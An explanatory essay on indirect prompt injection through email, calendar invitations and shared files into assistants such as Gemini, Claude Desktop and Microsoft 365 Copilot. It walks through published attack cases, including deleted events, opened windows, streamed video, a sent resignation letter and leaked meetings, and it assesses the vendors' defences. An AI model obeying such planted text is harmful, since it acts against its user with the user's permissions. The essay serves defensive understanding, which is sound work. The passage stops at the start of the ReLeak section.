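# Open write channels into personal workspaces as an attack surface for AI assistants

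## Why strangers can write into a calendar, inbox or drive, and what an assistant changes

An open write channel is a feature of a personal or company workspace that lets outsiders place text or files there without prior approval. Email is the oldest example. Calendar invitations, shared files and contact requests work in much the same way, since the sender needs only an address or a user name. For a long time, this openness exposed people to spam and fraud, which they handled by ignoring what they did not trust.

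With an AI assistant, the user is no longer the only one who reads what strangers send. An assistant is a language model connected to a user's mail, calendar, files or messages, often with tools that act on them. Google's Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT can all be connected this way. When the user asks a question, the assistant searches the user's data and reads what it finds, including text written by strangers. If that text contains instructions, the model may follow them. Placing instructions in content that an assistant later reads while working for someone else is called indirect prompt injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*, and they already expected attackers to email instructions to personal assistants. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) listed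 emails, calendar invites and shared documents among the places where the company's browser agent could encounter untrusted instructions.

### Four channels built for strangers

Anyone who knows a person's email address can write to them. Most of email's value comes from this openness, since a customer's first enquiry, a job application and a message from a lost friend all come from people the recipient has not approved. Mail services therefore accept messages from strangers, use a spam filter to remove most of the junk, and leave the reader to judge the rest.

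Calendars can display an invitation before the invitee accepts it, because a proposed time is easiest to judge beside whatever else is planned for that hour. According to Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar*, the "From everyone" setting automatically adds every invitation sent directly to a user's address to their calendar, though stricter settings exist. With that setting, a stranger's event appears alongside the user's own appointments and meetings.

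File sharing grew out of collaboration between people who may have no other connection. Until July 2021, anyone with a Google account could share a file with any user whose email address they knew, according to gHacks' *Google's solution to fight Google Drive Sharing Spam is inadequate*. The recipient got an email or notification, and the file stayed in their list of shared items whether or not they wanted it. Google then let users block a sharer, which also removes everything that person has already shared with them (Google, 2021). Blocking works on one person at a time and only after a first unwanted file has arrived, so other strangers could still share files with the user.

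Contact requests on messaging services and professional networks are meant for people who are not yet connected. Of the four channels, this one comes closest to requiring permission, because the recipient has to accept before a conversation starts. But the request itself includes at least a name and often a short note, and that text arrives without anyone's approval.

The table sets the four side by side. A connector, in the last row, is software that gives an assistant access to another service.

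| Channel | Who can write | What the person normally sees | What an assistant may read | Old safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone with the address | Sender and subject, and the body on opening | The text of any message its search returns, opened or not | Spam filter; not replying, not clicking |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone with the address, under open settings | A title in a time slot | The title and details of every event in the period | Declining, deleting or ignoring |
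| Shared file | Anyone with an account on the service and the address | A notification and a file name in a list | File names, and the text of documents that match a search | Leaving the file unopened; reporting or blocking the sharer |
| Contact request | Anyone who can find the profile | A name and perhaps a short note | The name and note, if a connector passes them on | Refusing or ignoring |

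Nearly everything in the last column depends on a person seeing an item and not acting on it. Even the button for reporting a file, described in Google's *Mark or unmark spam in Drive*, is useful only if someone notices the file and decides it is unwanted. Not acting was a good defence because text on a screen has no effect by itself. A fraudulent invoice in an unread message, for example, costs nobody any money.

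People are partly protected because they skip many of the items strangers send them, and an assistant weakens that protection in two ways. It reads items the person would have skipped, since skimming a crowded inbox is a chore people want to hand over. If it has tools, it can also go from reading an item to acting on it with little in between. The sender's task becomes easier too, because the item has to turn up in a search rather than tempt a person into clicking. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested attacks on Gemini in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, assuming an attacker of ordinary technical skill who knew the target's email address and could send them an email or invitation.

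### From "what is on today?" to an answer

Google offers new users of Gemini's connection to Gmail, Drive and Calendar sample requests such as "What's on my calendar today?" Roughly the following happens between the question and the answer.

1. The user types the request. The assistant's software combines it with the developer's standing instructions and with the earlier part of the conversation.
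2. A model works out what it needs. In Gemini, as Nassi and colleagues describe it, a central model called the orchestrator plans a series of tasks and gives each to a specialised agent. Here it picks the calendar agent, whose tools can list events and also create, change and delete them.
3. The agent lists the day's events. This is retrieval, the step in which the system searches the user's data for matching items. The search condition is a date, and a stranger's invitation for today meets it as well as the user's own entries do.
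4. The software places the results in the context, which is all the text a model is given when it produces an answer, whoever wrote it. Microsoft calls the equivalent step in Copilot grounding: the system enriches the user's prompt with content from the user's files and messages and sends the enlarged prompt to the model.
5. The model writes. Usually it writes an answer, but it can also write a tool call, a short structured request that the surrounding software carries out, for instance to create an event or send a message. The result goes back into the context and the model continues from there.

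The fifth step is dangerous, but it also makes these products worth having. Another of Google's sample requests has Gemini check a friend's email about a weekend trip and add the trip to the calendar. Here, the text of an incoming email rightly determines the date, place and event title in a tool call. A rule that incoming text must never influence an action would make this request impossible. The user wants Gemini to take the date from the friend's email but would strongly object if the email also determined which other events to delete. However, the user has never written that distinction down.

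Microsoft says Copilot draws its context from work data that includes emails, files, chats, meetings and people. Some products also no longer wait for a request from the user. Gemini generates Google's *Daily Brief* every morning from the user's email, calendar and earlier chats. Google first offered the feature to paying subscribers and has begun extending it to free users in the United States, according to Android Central's *Gemini's Daily Brief drops its subscription fee*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work across whichever apps the user connects.

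Security researchers call an attack zero-click when the victim doesn't have to act on the malicious item itself, though the victim often still has to make an ordinary request to the assistant. Nassi and colleagues were unsure whether to count asking about the day's meetings as a click, since people do it several times a day, and called it a "1/2-click". If the assistant prepares a briefing automatically each morning, the victim doesn't have to make even that request.

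### One stream of text

The model receives the standing instructions, the user's request and the stranger's invitation as a single input. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments in which language models process text. The model then predicts what should come next. Simon Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection in 2022 for its resemblance to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it.

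*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over to prompt injection. Web developers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the values separately, so that the database can never run a value as a command. This works because databases already handle commands and values differently. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can put markers around a stranger's text and train a model to give marked text less authority, but the markers are also text, and the model respects them only with some probability.

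Current models can tell trusted commands from untrusted data much of the time, but they do it by learned judgement, and nothing in their design guarantees that this judgement is correct. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. The same article describes a 2025 email attack that succeeded in half of the test runs with one particular user request. Schneier's statement in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) that such systems have "no ability to separate trusted commands from untrusted data" is therefore too strong as a description of current models. Still, OpenAI wrote in its December 2025 article on Atlas that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

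Better judgement will not settle everything either, because the text often lacks the information needed to tell a legitimate instruction from an attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line telling the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. If the user has asked for a summary, the line is part of what the summary should cover, but if the user has asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate command. The sender matters too. A request for details of a share offering may be routine from a colleague and an attack from anyone else. A filter given only the sentence cannot tell these cases apart, because that requires knowing what the user asked for and who wrote the sentence.

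### The user's rights and the stranger's words

Companies that deploy assistants often begin their security review with access permissions, which vendors address well. Microsoft, for example, states that Copilot can access only what the signed-in user may see. This stops a junior employee from using Copilot to read the board's papers.

A permission system can't stop an attack that arrives in a stranger's email, because the stranger never signs in and so makes no request that the system could refuse. The victim is the one signed in, and the assistant searches and acts with the victim's rights. When the model follows an instruction from an outside message and opens a confidential file, every check passes, because the user is entitled to open that file. Nassi and colleagues built their threat model on this point. The attacker supplies some text, and the assistant acts on it with the permissions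 it already has.

Security researchers have long called this pattern the confused deputy, in which a program with high privileges is tricked into using them for someone who has few. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it acts, but a model working from one stream of text can't reliably make that check. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the same gap as an authority mismatch. Someone who writes a web page or sends an email has the right to decide what it says, but not to redefine the user's task.

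David C passes on a simple remedy from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Nobody would let a random correspondent search the company's files, so an assistant should not be able to search them while reading that correspondent's email. The principle is hard to fault but hard to apply in a product, because almost every inbox holds outside mail, and an assistant that gave up its tools whenever it read some would be without them for much of the day. Software would also have to track who wrote each passage in the context, which ordinary assistants were not built to do.

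### The lethal trifecta

Willison's 2025 essay offers a quick test for whether an assistant could leak its user's data. He checks whether it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. An attacker who can reach an assistant with all three may be able to make it fetch private data and exfiltrate it, meaning send it to someone not entitled to it.

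As a harmless example, suppose a neighbour Ana has never met invites her to a street clean-up on Saturday and writes in the description that volunteers should reply with their T-shirt size. Ana asks her assistant what is on this weekend. The assistant can read her mail, where an old clothing order lists a medium, and can send email without asking her first. If the model treats the neighbour's line as a task, it looks up her size and emails it to the neighbour, though Ana only wanted a list of events.

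Each of the three parts is necessary. An assistant connected only to the calendar could not have found the clothing order. If the calendar had held only events Ana entered herself, it would have had no line about T-shirts for the assistant to act on. And if the assistant had been unable to send anything, it could at worst have mentioned her size in its answer to her. The neighbour meant no harm, and if Ana had told the assistant to sign her up, the reply would have been helpful. But someone who wanted an account number from an old email could send an invitation to try to get it the same way.

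Everyday assistants easily meet all three conditions. Mail alone can be enough, since an inbox holds private data and accepts messages from strangers, and Google advertises that Gemini can draft replies and send emails. Data can also leave through anything that makes a web request, which Willison says includes loading an image or showing a link for the user to click. By June 2025 he could list more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft, most recently Microsoft 365 Copilot, through the flaw known as EchoLeak. He notes that vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the specific route the data took. Those fixes protect users of the product as shipped, but not someone who recreates the combination by adding connectors from several suppliers.

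The test establishes whether a leak is possible but not how likely it is. A well-trained model behind good controls may have all three parts and still resist nearly every attempt.

### Harm that needs no way out

The trifecta tests for data theft, but an assistant can also do a good deal of damage without any data leaving the workspace. Nassi and colleagues sent a malicious calendar invitation to their own account, then asked Gemini to read out the week's events, and Gemini deleted one of the events. In other trials, it opened the windows and switched on the boiler in an apartment with connected appliances. They rated the deletion as minor because the user can restore the event, and opening the windows as severe because a burglar could climb in. Google has since added defences against these attacks.

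In OpenAI's automated testing of Atlas, a test user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent read a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. The letter contained no secret, so a safeguard that checked only for leaked data would not have stopped it.

For cases like these, OpenAI uses a wider test borrowed from conventional software security. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sinks include sending data out, deleting an event and resigning from a job on the user's behalf.

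Even this wider scheme fits false summaries badly, because they need no tool. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that injected text could make a model misreport documents and emails, including those written by other people. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes a test scenario in which a user asks for a summary of a document such as an audit memo. Text planted in the document reverses the recorded decision, and the agent reports a rejection as an approval without any sign of a problem. No data leaves the workspace, and there is no tool call to block or confirm. The user could catch the error by reading the memo, but that would defeat the purpose of asking for a summary.

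## Calendar invitations read by Gemini and Claude

The deleted event and the opened windows were two results from a larger study. Nassi, Cohen and Yair reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, gave the company the 90 days it asked for, and published in August. They describe 14 attack scenarios against three products: the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app, and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They attacked only their own accounts. Most of their demonstrations began with a calendar invitation, though they also used emails and shared documents. If the user's settings allowed invitations from strangers, an attacker could deliver the attack through the invitation's title alone. The user then only had to ask Gemini about upcoming events and continue the conversation.

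### From an event title to the rest of the phone

Nassi and colleagues sort the scenarios into five classes by how far the planted text gets. Short-term context poisoning affects a single conversation and needs no tool. In one test, Google Assistant read abuse aloud to a user who had asked about meetings. In another, Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project and supplied the link. In long-term memory poisoning, Gemini saves the planted text among its memories of the user and brings it into later conversations.

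In the other classes, Gemini takes an action. Tool misuse stays inside the calendar, where the agent that read the invitation deletes or adds an event. Automatic agent invocation crosses to another Google service, which let an invitation control Google Home to switch on the boiler and lights and open the windows. Automatic app invocation reaches separate programs on an Android phone. Gemini started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, and it opened a web page that began a download and recorded the phone's approximate location. It also used the browser to send out the titles of six meetings and, in another test, the subject line of an email.

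Google had tried to prevent this kind of crossing. In Gemini, only the orchestrator may start another agent, and each agent has a private context and returns only its output. However, the calendar agent's output is a list of events, and the sender of an invitation writes the event's title. The stranger's words therefore reached the orchestrator as part of a correct answer to the user's question. Because the orchestrator can call every other agent, those words could influence its calls without breaking Google's rule.

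The paper describes all 14 scenarios as demonstrated, but only 11 ran on Google's live products. The other three rest on argument or on someone else's work. The researchers inferred from the crowdfunding link that phishing was possible, since an attacker could have supplied a link to a fake login page instead. For disinformation stored in Gemini's memory, they relied on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. They argued from the leaked subject line that a worm could email itself from each victim to the victim's contacts.

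### How the study scores risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard car makers use to assess cyber threats, to assess threats to people who use AI assistants. They rate each threat's impact and likelihood, then use a grid to combine the two into one of six ratings, from very low to critical.

The overall impact rating is the worst of four ratings, for money, daily life, safety and privacy. Opening the windows is rated only a minor disruption to daily life, because the user can close them again. It is rated severe for safety, because a burglar could get in, and critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the resident at home. The overall impact is therefore critical.

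Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. A typical calendar attack needs an ordinary laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2), no special timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and an everyday question from the user (2). The average is 2.5, which rates as "very likely" because that category starts at 2.4. Phishing rates lower, at "likely", because the victim also has to type in their details.

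The last column of the table gives the researchers' estimate of the risk with the defences they propose.

| Scenario | Class | Risk | Estimate with proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive speech | Short-term context poisoning | High | Low |
| Promotional spam | Short-term context poisoning | Medium | Very low |
| Phishing (argued) | Short-term context poisoning | Very high | Medium |
| Disinformation (shown earlier by Rehberger) | Long-term memory poisoning | Low | Very low |
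| Deleting or adding events | Tool misuse | Medium | Very low |
| Opening windows | Automatic agent invocation | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | Automatic agent invocation | High | Low |
| Switching lights | Automatic agent invocation | High | Low |
| Downloading a file | Automatic app invocation | Medium | Very low |
| Locating the user | Automatic app invocation | High | Low |
| Streaming video of the user | Automatic app invocation | Critical | Medium |
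| Leaking meetings | Automatic app invocation | Very high | Medium |
| Leaking emails | Automatic app invocation | Critical | Medium |
| Email worm (argued) | Automatic app invocation | Critical | Medium |

The paper's headline figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its list has ten such threats out of 14, or 71%. The 73% probably comes from counting the video call twice, since the paper's table has one row for the call started by an invitation and another for the call started by an email.

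The "very likely" rating here is based on six scores that measure how little an attacker needs. They don't measure how often Gemini follows the planted text, or how many people are trying to make it do so. Some of the impact levels are also high for what the tests showed. For example, the email test leaked one subject line, and the researchers rated it as they would the theft of whole emails or passwords.

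Still, the headline result doesn't depend on small differences in judgement. A reader who thinks the attacks are harder than the researchers do can subtract up to four points from the 15, and every threat rated high or above will still be rated high or above.

### Google's fixes and the lower rating

Google described its defences in June 2025, two months before the study appeared. According to Nassi and colleagues, these defences either failed or were not yet in place during their tests. In a later statement on the study, Google named three defences that it had introduced or strengthened in response.

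- **Content classifiers.** These are separate models, trained on known attacks, that check the emails and files Gemini retrieves. As Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains, Gemini then answers normally, leaves out the harmful items or refuses to answer, depending on how much of the material the classifiers flag.
- **Suspicious-link removal.** Gemini checks links against Google's list of unsafe sites and replaces bad ones with a notice. It also doesn't load images from outside addresses.
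- **User confirmations.** Gemini asks for explicit approval before risky operations that involve Workspace data, more than one application or a device in the home.

Google says it reran the researchers' own attacks, along with many variations, and that its defences held. It published no figures.

The lower ratings in the table's last column are the researchers' estimate of what their own list of defences would achieve. They are not results from testing Google's fixes, despite the phrase "deployed mitigations" in the paper's abstract. Like Google's, the researchers' list includes confirmations, but it also has simple rules for spotting abnormal input and limits on how many tools Gemini may use in one turn. The researchers also propose running each request twice, with and without the outside data, and asking the user to confirm if the results differ. This would catch the boiler attack, but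 it would also interrupt someone who had asked Gemini to add a friend's trip to the calendar, because the friend's email is supposed to change the result in that case.

Nassi and colleagues get their lower ratings by assuming that beating the full set of defences would take doctoral-level AI skills, a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of work. The average likelihood score then drops to 7/6, or 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which an attack stops counting as "unlikely". If any one of those assumptions overstates the difficulty by a single point, the average rises to 1.33 and all six threats now rated medium go back to high, whereas the original ratings would hold despite an error of several points.

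### The word "theoretical"

In its statement, Google said the paper detailed "theoretical indirect prompt injection techniques". By then the researchers had used Google's live service to open a real window and had sent Google the videos. In the longer version of the statement, Google credited them with helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". Schneier recommended the paper as research on "practical attacks", which is a more accurate description.

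Google may have meant "theoretical" in the sense that nobody was known to have used the techniques against a real victim. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* called such attacks "exceedingly rare" when the study came out, and quoted Andy Wen, a security director at Google Workspace, as saying that the problem is "going to be with us for a while". But "theoretical" is wrong as a description of what attackers could do with an email address and an afternoon's work, which is what the study examined.

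### Private meetings copied into a new event

In January 2026, the security company Miggo showed that attackers could still use a calendar invitation to extract private information through Gemini. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) describes the test. The invitation's description contained instructions, which had no effect until the user asked a question such as whether they were free on Saturday. To answer, Gemini read the calendar, including the invitation. It then summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, created a new event with the summary in its description, and told the user that the time was free.

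SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the new calendar event was visible to the attacker "in some enterprise configurations", so the attack mainly endangered companies. Google confirmed the finding and has since blocked the attack.

Google's removal of suspicious links could not have helped, because the attack didn't need a link. The data stayed in Google Calendar, where the attacker could read it. An event that other people can see meets the outside communication condition of Willison's lethal trifecta just as well as the web request or email people tend to picture. An assistant connected only to a shared calendar can therefore meet all three conditions, since the calendar holds private meetings, accepts text from strangers and displays new entries to others.

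User confirmations evidently didn't stop the attack either. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, it created its deceptive events without user interaction. When Google explained its confirmations in June 2025, its example of a risky operation was deleting an event. In Miggo's test, the harm came from what the new event contained and who could see it, although creating an event looks much safer than deleting one, since nothing is lost and the user can remove it. A list that identifies dangerous operations by tool name will miss cases like this.

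The classifiers had a similar difficulty. Miggo's researchers argue that the instructions looked plausible on their own and became dangerous only when combined with what Gemini was permitted to do. Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, said in Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) that the attack exploits the way Gemini "automatically ingests and interprets event data to be helpful". According to Android Authority, he also said that Gemini could still be manipulated despite the changes Google had made after the 2025 study.

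Miggo's success shows that Google's fixes protected users less broadly than a reader of the 2025 statement might have assumed. It doesn't contradict Google's claim that its defences held against the reported attacks and variations on them, because Miggo found a different route. We also can't estimate from one success how often such attempts fail.

Google has since given a more cautious account. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". He describes a cycle in which Google collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variants of them, retrains its defences on some of the variants and tests the defences on the rest. A central policy engine controls confirmations, link removal and which tools Gemini may use together.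 Staff can change these controls by editing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a model.

That arrangement suits a case like Miggo's, where a new rule can close the route soon after someone reports it. For routes that nobody has reported, Google depends more on its classifiers and on Gemini's training to resist attacks. Gavish says this training has reduced the success rate of attacks but doesn't say by how much, so outsiders can't judge how many still get through.

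### What a confirmation prompt can catch

A confirmation prompt restores some of the protection people had when they judged each item themselves. It works best when the proposed action is unrelated to the request. A user who asked for a list of meetings and is then asked to approve opening the windows will probably refuse, and will know something is wrong.

Asking the user for approval works much less well when the action fits the conversation. Someone arranging their week expects to see new events. If Gemini had asked Miggo's hypothetical victim to approve one, a prompt showing only the title and time would have given them little reason to refuse. A useful prompt would have to show the full description and who could see it, and the user would have to read both. Showing that the instruction to create the event came from a stranger's invitation would help even more, but the software would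 need a record of the instruction's source.

People also tire of frequent approval prompts. Nassi and colleagues suggest asking for approval before any operation that involves outside data, and whenever an agent uses more than one tool in a single turn. In a calendar, that covers a lot of ordinary use, because other people sent many of the events. For example, Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* suggests asking Gemini when the day's last meeting with someone is, then telling it to change the time. Many users would learn to approve without looking if Gemini asked at every such step, but if it asked only about a short list of operations, an attacker could look for one that isn't on the list.

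The researchers also propose a countdown with a cancel button before Gemini acts, but they leave it out of their risk estimate because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. Confirmation prompts, which they do include, also rely on the user. However, if the user is distracted, a confirmation prompt stops the action, whereas a countdown lets it go ahead.

Prompts of this kind don't help against false summaries or the abuse that Google Assistant read aloud. Some products also let users turn the prompts off, which became the central point in a dispute about Claude.

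### Claude and a tool that runs programs

On 9 February 2026, the browser security company LayerX reported that a single calendar event could let an outsider run programs on the computer of someone using Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app. According to the report, *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, the flaw affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions.

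Claude's desktop extensions are connectors that users install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. They follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic developed for linking models to tools and data. According to LayerX, they ran without the kind of sandbox that isolates Chrome extensions from the rest of the computer, so they could read any file, use stored passwords, run commands and change system settings.

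LayerX's test needed two connectors on the same computer, one that read Google Calendar and another, Desktop Commander, that could run any program. The user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it", and one event contained instructions to fetch code and run it. Claude passed the instructions to Desktop Commander, which carried them out without a confirmation prompt.

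In the attacks on Gemini, Nassi and colleagues' user had asked only to hear about events, whereas LayerX's user had asked Claude to do something about them. As in Chang and colleagues' example of the completed report, that request gave Claude some authority to act on what it found. LayerX argues that a human assistant would have taken the request to mean resolving clashes between meetings, which is surely right. But neither the user's wording nor the software limited Claude to that.

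### A severity score of 10

LayerX gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for security flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* confirms that LayerX's researcher Roy Paz set the score himself. The score fairly reflects the potential damage, since someone who can run programs on a computer can do almost anything its owner can.

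The score is much less useful as a measure of how many people were in danger. CVSS assumes the vulnerable set-up is in place, so a flaw can score 10 even if few people have that set-up. CVSS also reserves its top score for flaws that need no action by a user. LayerX's attack began with a user's request to Claude, but LayerX counted it as zero-click, which affects the score.

The number of users exposed to the attack LayerX tested could be far below 10,000. A person was exposed only if they had connected a calendar, installed a tool that runs programs and let that tool run without asking permission. LayerX doesn't say how many people had done all three, but anyone who had could have lost control of their computer.

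### Anthropic's refusal and the changes since

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it "falls outside our current threat model". The company describes these connectors as local development tools that users choose, configure and grant permissions to. A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that the attack requires the victim to have intentionally installed the tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts". Anthropic advised users to be as cautious with the connectors as with any third-party software.

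The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* reports a less flattering explanation from LayerX, which said that Anthropic regarded the behaviour as part of a design that favours autonomy, and that a fix would make Claude less useful by limiting how freely it could combine tools. This is compatible with the earlier explanation, which concerns who accepted the risk rather than what would be lost by removing it.

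The Model Context Protocol project's guide to local tools says that Claude uses them "with your approval". LayerX reported that no approval prompt appeared during the attack, and Anthropic replied that the user must have switched prompts off. If Anthropic is right, the user had already removed the safeguard, so the attack didn't bypass it.

The Claude Desktop release notes that Anthropic (2026) published between 5 and 23 June include no change aimed at LayerX's finding. Two entries are related, but they apply only to companies that run Claude through outside providers such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic stopped letting users in those companies install connector extensions from files on their own computers. It also fixed a bug that had made the app ignore an administrator's default policy for tools not listed by name. Before the fix, administrators who had set such a default may have wrongly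 believed that it applied to those tools.

Anthropic's documentation for those deployments says administrators can install connectors for everyone in an organisation and set each tool to run freely, ask first or stay blocked. Organisations can also keep an allowlist of desktop extensions, though Anthropic warns that it doesn't protect against someone tampering with an extension's files after installation. A company could use these settings to block Desktop Commander or make it ask every time. But the settings don't include rules about combinations, such as letting the tool run freely except when Claude has just read an outsider's invitation.

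### Who answers for the combination

Anthropic has a reasonable case about the installation. Desktop Commander is designed to run commands, and anyone who installs it and turns off the prompts has accepted a serious risk. Many programmers want to work without prompts because an assistant that asks before every command is tiresome to use.

But the user had separately allowed Claude to read the calendar and to run commands, and neither permission allowed everyone who can send an invitation to run commands too. Anthropic's comparison with third-party software fails here because installing a program that accepts typed commands doesn't normally let other people enter commands through the calendar. They could do so in this case because Claude, which Anthropic builds, connected the two tools.

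LayerX goes too far in the other direction when it says that there is "no legitimate scenario" for passing calendar data to such a tool without explicit consent. A programmer might well schedule a weekly backup in the calendar and want Claude to run it without being asked. But the programmer would lose very little if Claude asked for confirmation whenever the event came from someone else.

A rule requiring approval for certain combinations of tools is easier for Google to write than for Anthropic. Google owns the calendar, the home controls and the assistant, so it knows what each tool does. Anthropic would have to classify tools that other people write. That is still possible, because Anthropic distributes the extensions through its own marketplace and each one comes with a list of its functions. A label for tools that can run arbitrary programs would cover the worst cases.

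Paz calls for a model of "shared responsibility" that makes clear who must secure each layer of an AI tool. Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro offers users a rule of thumb, according to The Decoder, that an agent should have at most two of four capabilities at once: communicating externally, accessing sensitive data, processing untrusted content and storing things long term. An assistant that reads a calendar open to outside invitations already has two of these, so under this rule it could neither send messages nor keep a long-term memory. Schneider doesn't object to people exceeding the limit knowingly, but complains that many exceed it without thinking.

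Claude Desktop's one-click installation makes it easy to combine a calendar connector with a tool that runs programs. A user may add them in different weeks, and each choice may be sensible by itself. Anthropic should warn the user when they add the second connector, because it is in a better position than the user to recognize the risk of combining them.

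## Outside email read by Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search an employee's mailbox, which anyone can send email to, together with the company's files, chats and meetings. This risky combination comes with the product, whereas Claude Desktop users create it themselves by adding connectors. One research team has shown twice that a single outside email could lead Copilot to pass internal data to the sender.

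The team published its first attack, EchoLeak, in June 2025, while it was part of the start-up Aim Security. Cato Networks, a network security company, bought Aim that September. On 3 December 2026 the team, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks under the name ReLeak. Microsoft had fixed all four flaws by the time the details came out. The two disclosures allow an unusually direct comparison of Copilot's defences about eighteen months apart, because the team, product and entry point were the same.

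### How EchoLeak worked

An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee never had to open it. Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot searched for relevant material, and if the outsider's email was among the results, it entered the context together with internal documents and messages. The model then treated the email's instructions as part of its task and put internal information into its answer in a form that sent that information to the outsider's server when the answer appeared on screen.

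According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the outsider could obtain anything in Copilot's context this way. The flaw is CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Nobody has reported an attack on a real customer.

Fortune (2025), which Aim had briefed in advance, called EchoLeak the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, though the victim still had to ask the assistant something, as with the calendar attacks on Gemini. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) described the leak itself as an extended variant of attacks already known from other products. EchoLeak differed from those attacks because it needed no click and worked against an assistant that Microsoft sells to companies for use with their confidential documents.

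### What "LLM scope violation" means

Aim called its technique an "LLM scope violation", where scope means what a person is allowed to access. A stranger is allowed to email an employee, and the employee is allowed to read certain company files. In a scope violation, the stranger's email causes the model to use those files for the stranger's purposes without the employee asking for it.

This is a form of the confused deputy problem specific to language models. The new term is useful because it describes the fault whether or not the email is malicious. Suppose a real customer asks for the latest prices, and Copilot replies with an internal price list that includes the company's profit margins. The customer meant no harm, and a filter looking for attacks would have found nothing, but the email would still have caused Copilot to send internal data outside the company.

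Taken literally, though, a ban on scope violations would rule out some of Copilot's best uses. For example, an employee might ask Copilot to look up the internal delivery schedule and draft a reply to a customer's question about a late order. Here too, an outsider's words determine which internal data the model uses, but the employee asked for the draft and can read it before it goes out.

### The defences Copilot already had

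Copilot was not defenceless in early 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, identify three layers that the attack got through.

- **An injection classifier.** Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection is cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. Its classifier checks incoming text for instructions aimed at the assistant, much as Google's classifiers do for Gemini.
- **Link redaction.** Copilot removed outside links from its answers, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site.
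- **A content security policy.** This is a list that a web page gives the browser, naming the places from which the page may load images and other content. The browser refuses to load anything from elsewhere.

The classifier acts on incoming email, and the other two layers act on the model's output. None of them controls how the model processes the outsider's email and the company's documents once both are in the same context. If the classifier misses an email, only the model's own judgement keeps that email from influencing how the model handles the documents.

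The second and third layers can still prevent a theft at that point if they cover every route out. Their advantage is that software can apply them as fixed rules, whereas a classifier has to interpret language. But the rules have to list the right cases. If a policy permits an address it should block, the browser will allow the connection.

Reddy and Gujral recommend better filters and stricter content policies, which would strengthen the existing layers. To address the gap between those layers, they also recommend partitioning the prompt, so that the model handles trusted and untrusted text separately, and making access to data depend on provenance, meaning where the text behind a request came from. Microsoft's researchers have designed a provenance-based system, FIDES, but the defences Microsoft describes for Copilot still rely mainly on recognising attacks and blocking the routes by which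 data could leave.

### ReLeak's three ways out

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, Nexo Causal, 2026) describes three attack chains, each beginning with an email from outside. It divides the attack into the same steps as in EchoLeak, and again the employee doesn't have to open the email, click on anything or approve a permission. The chains differ only in how the data leaves.

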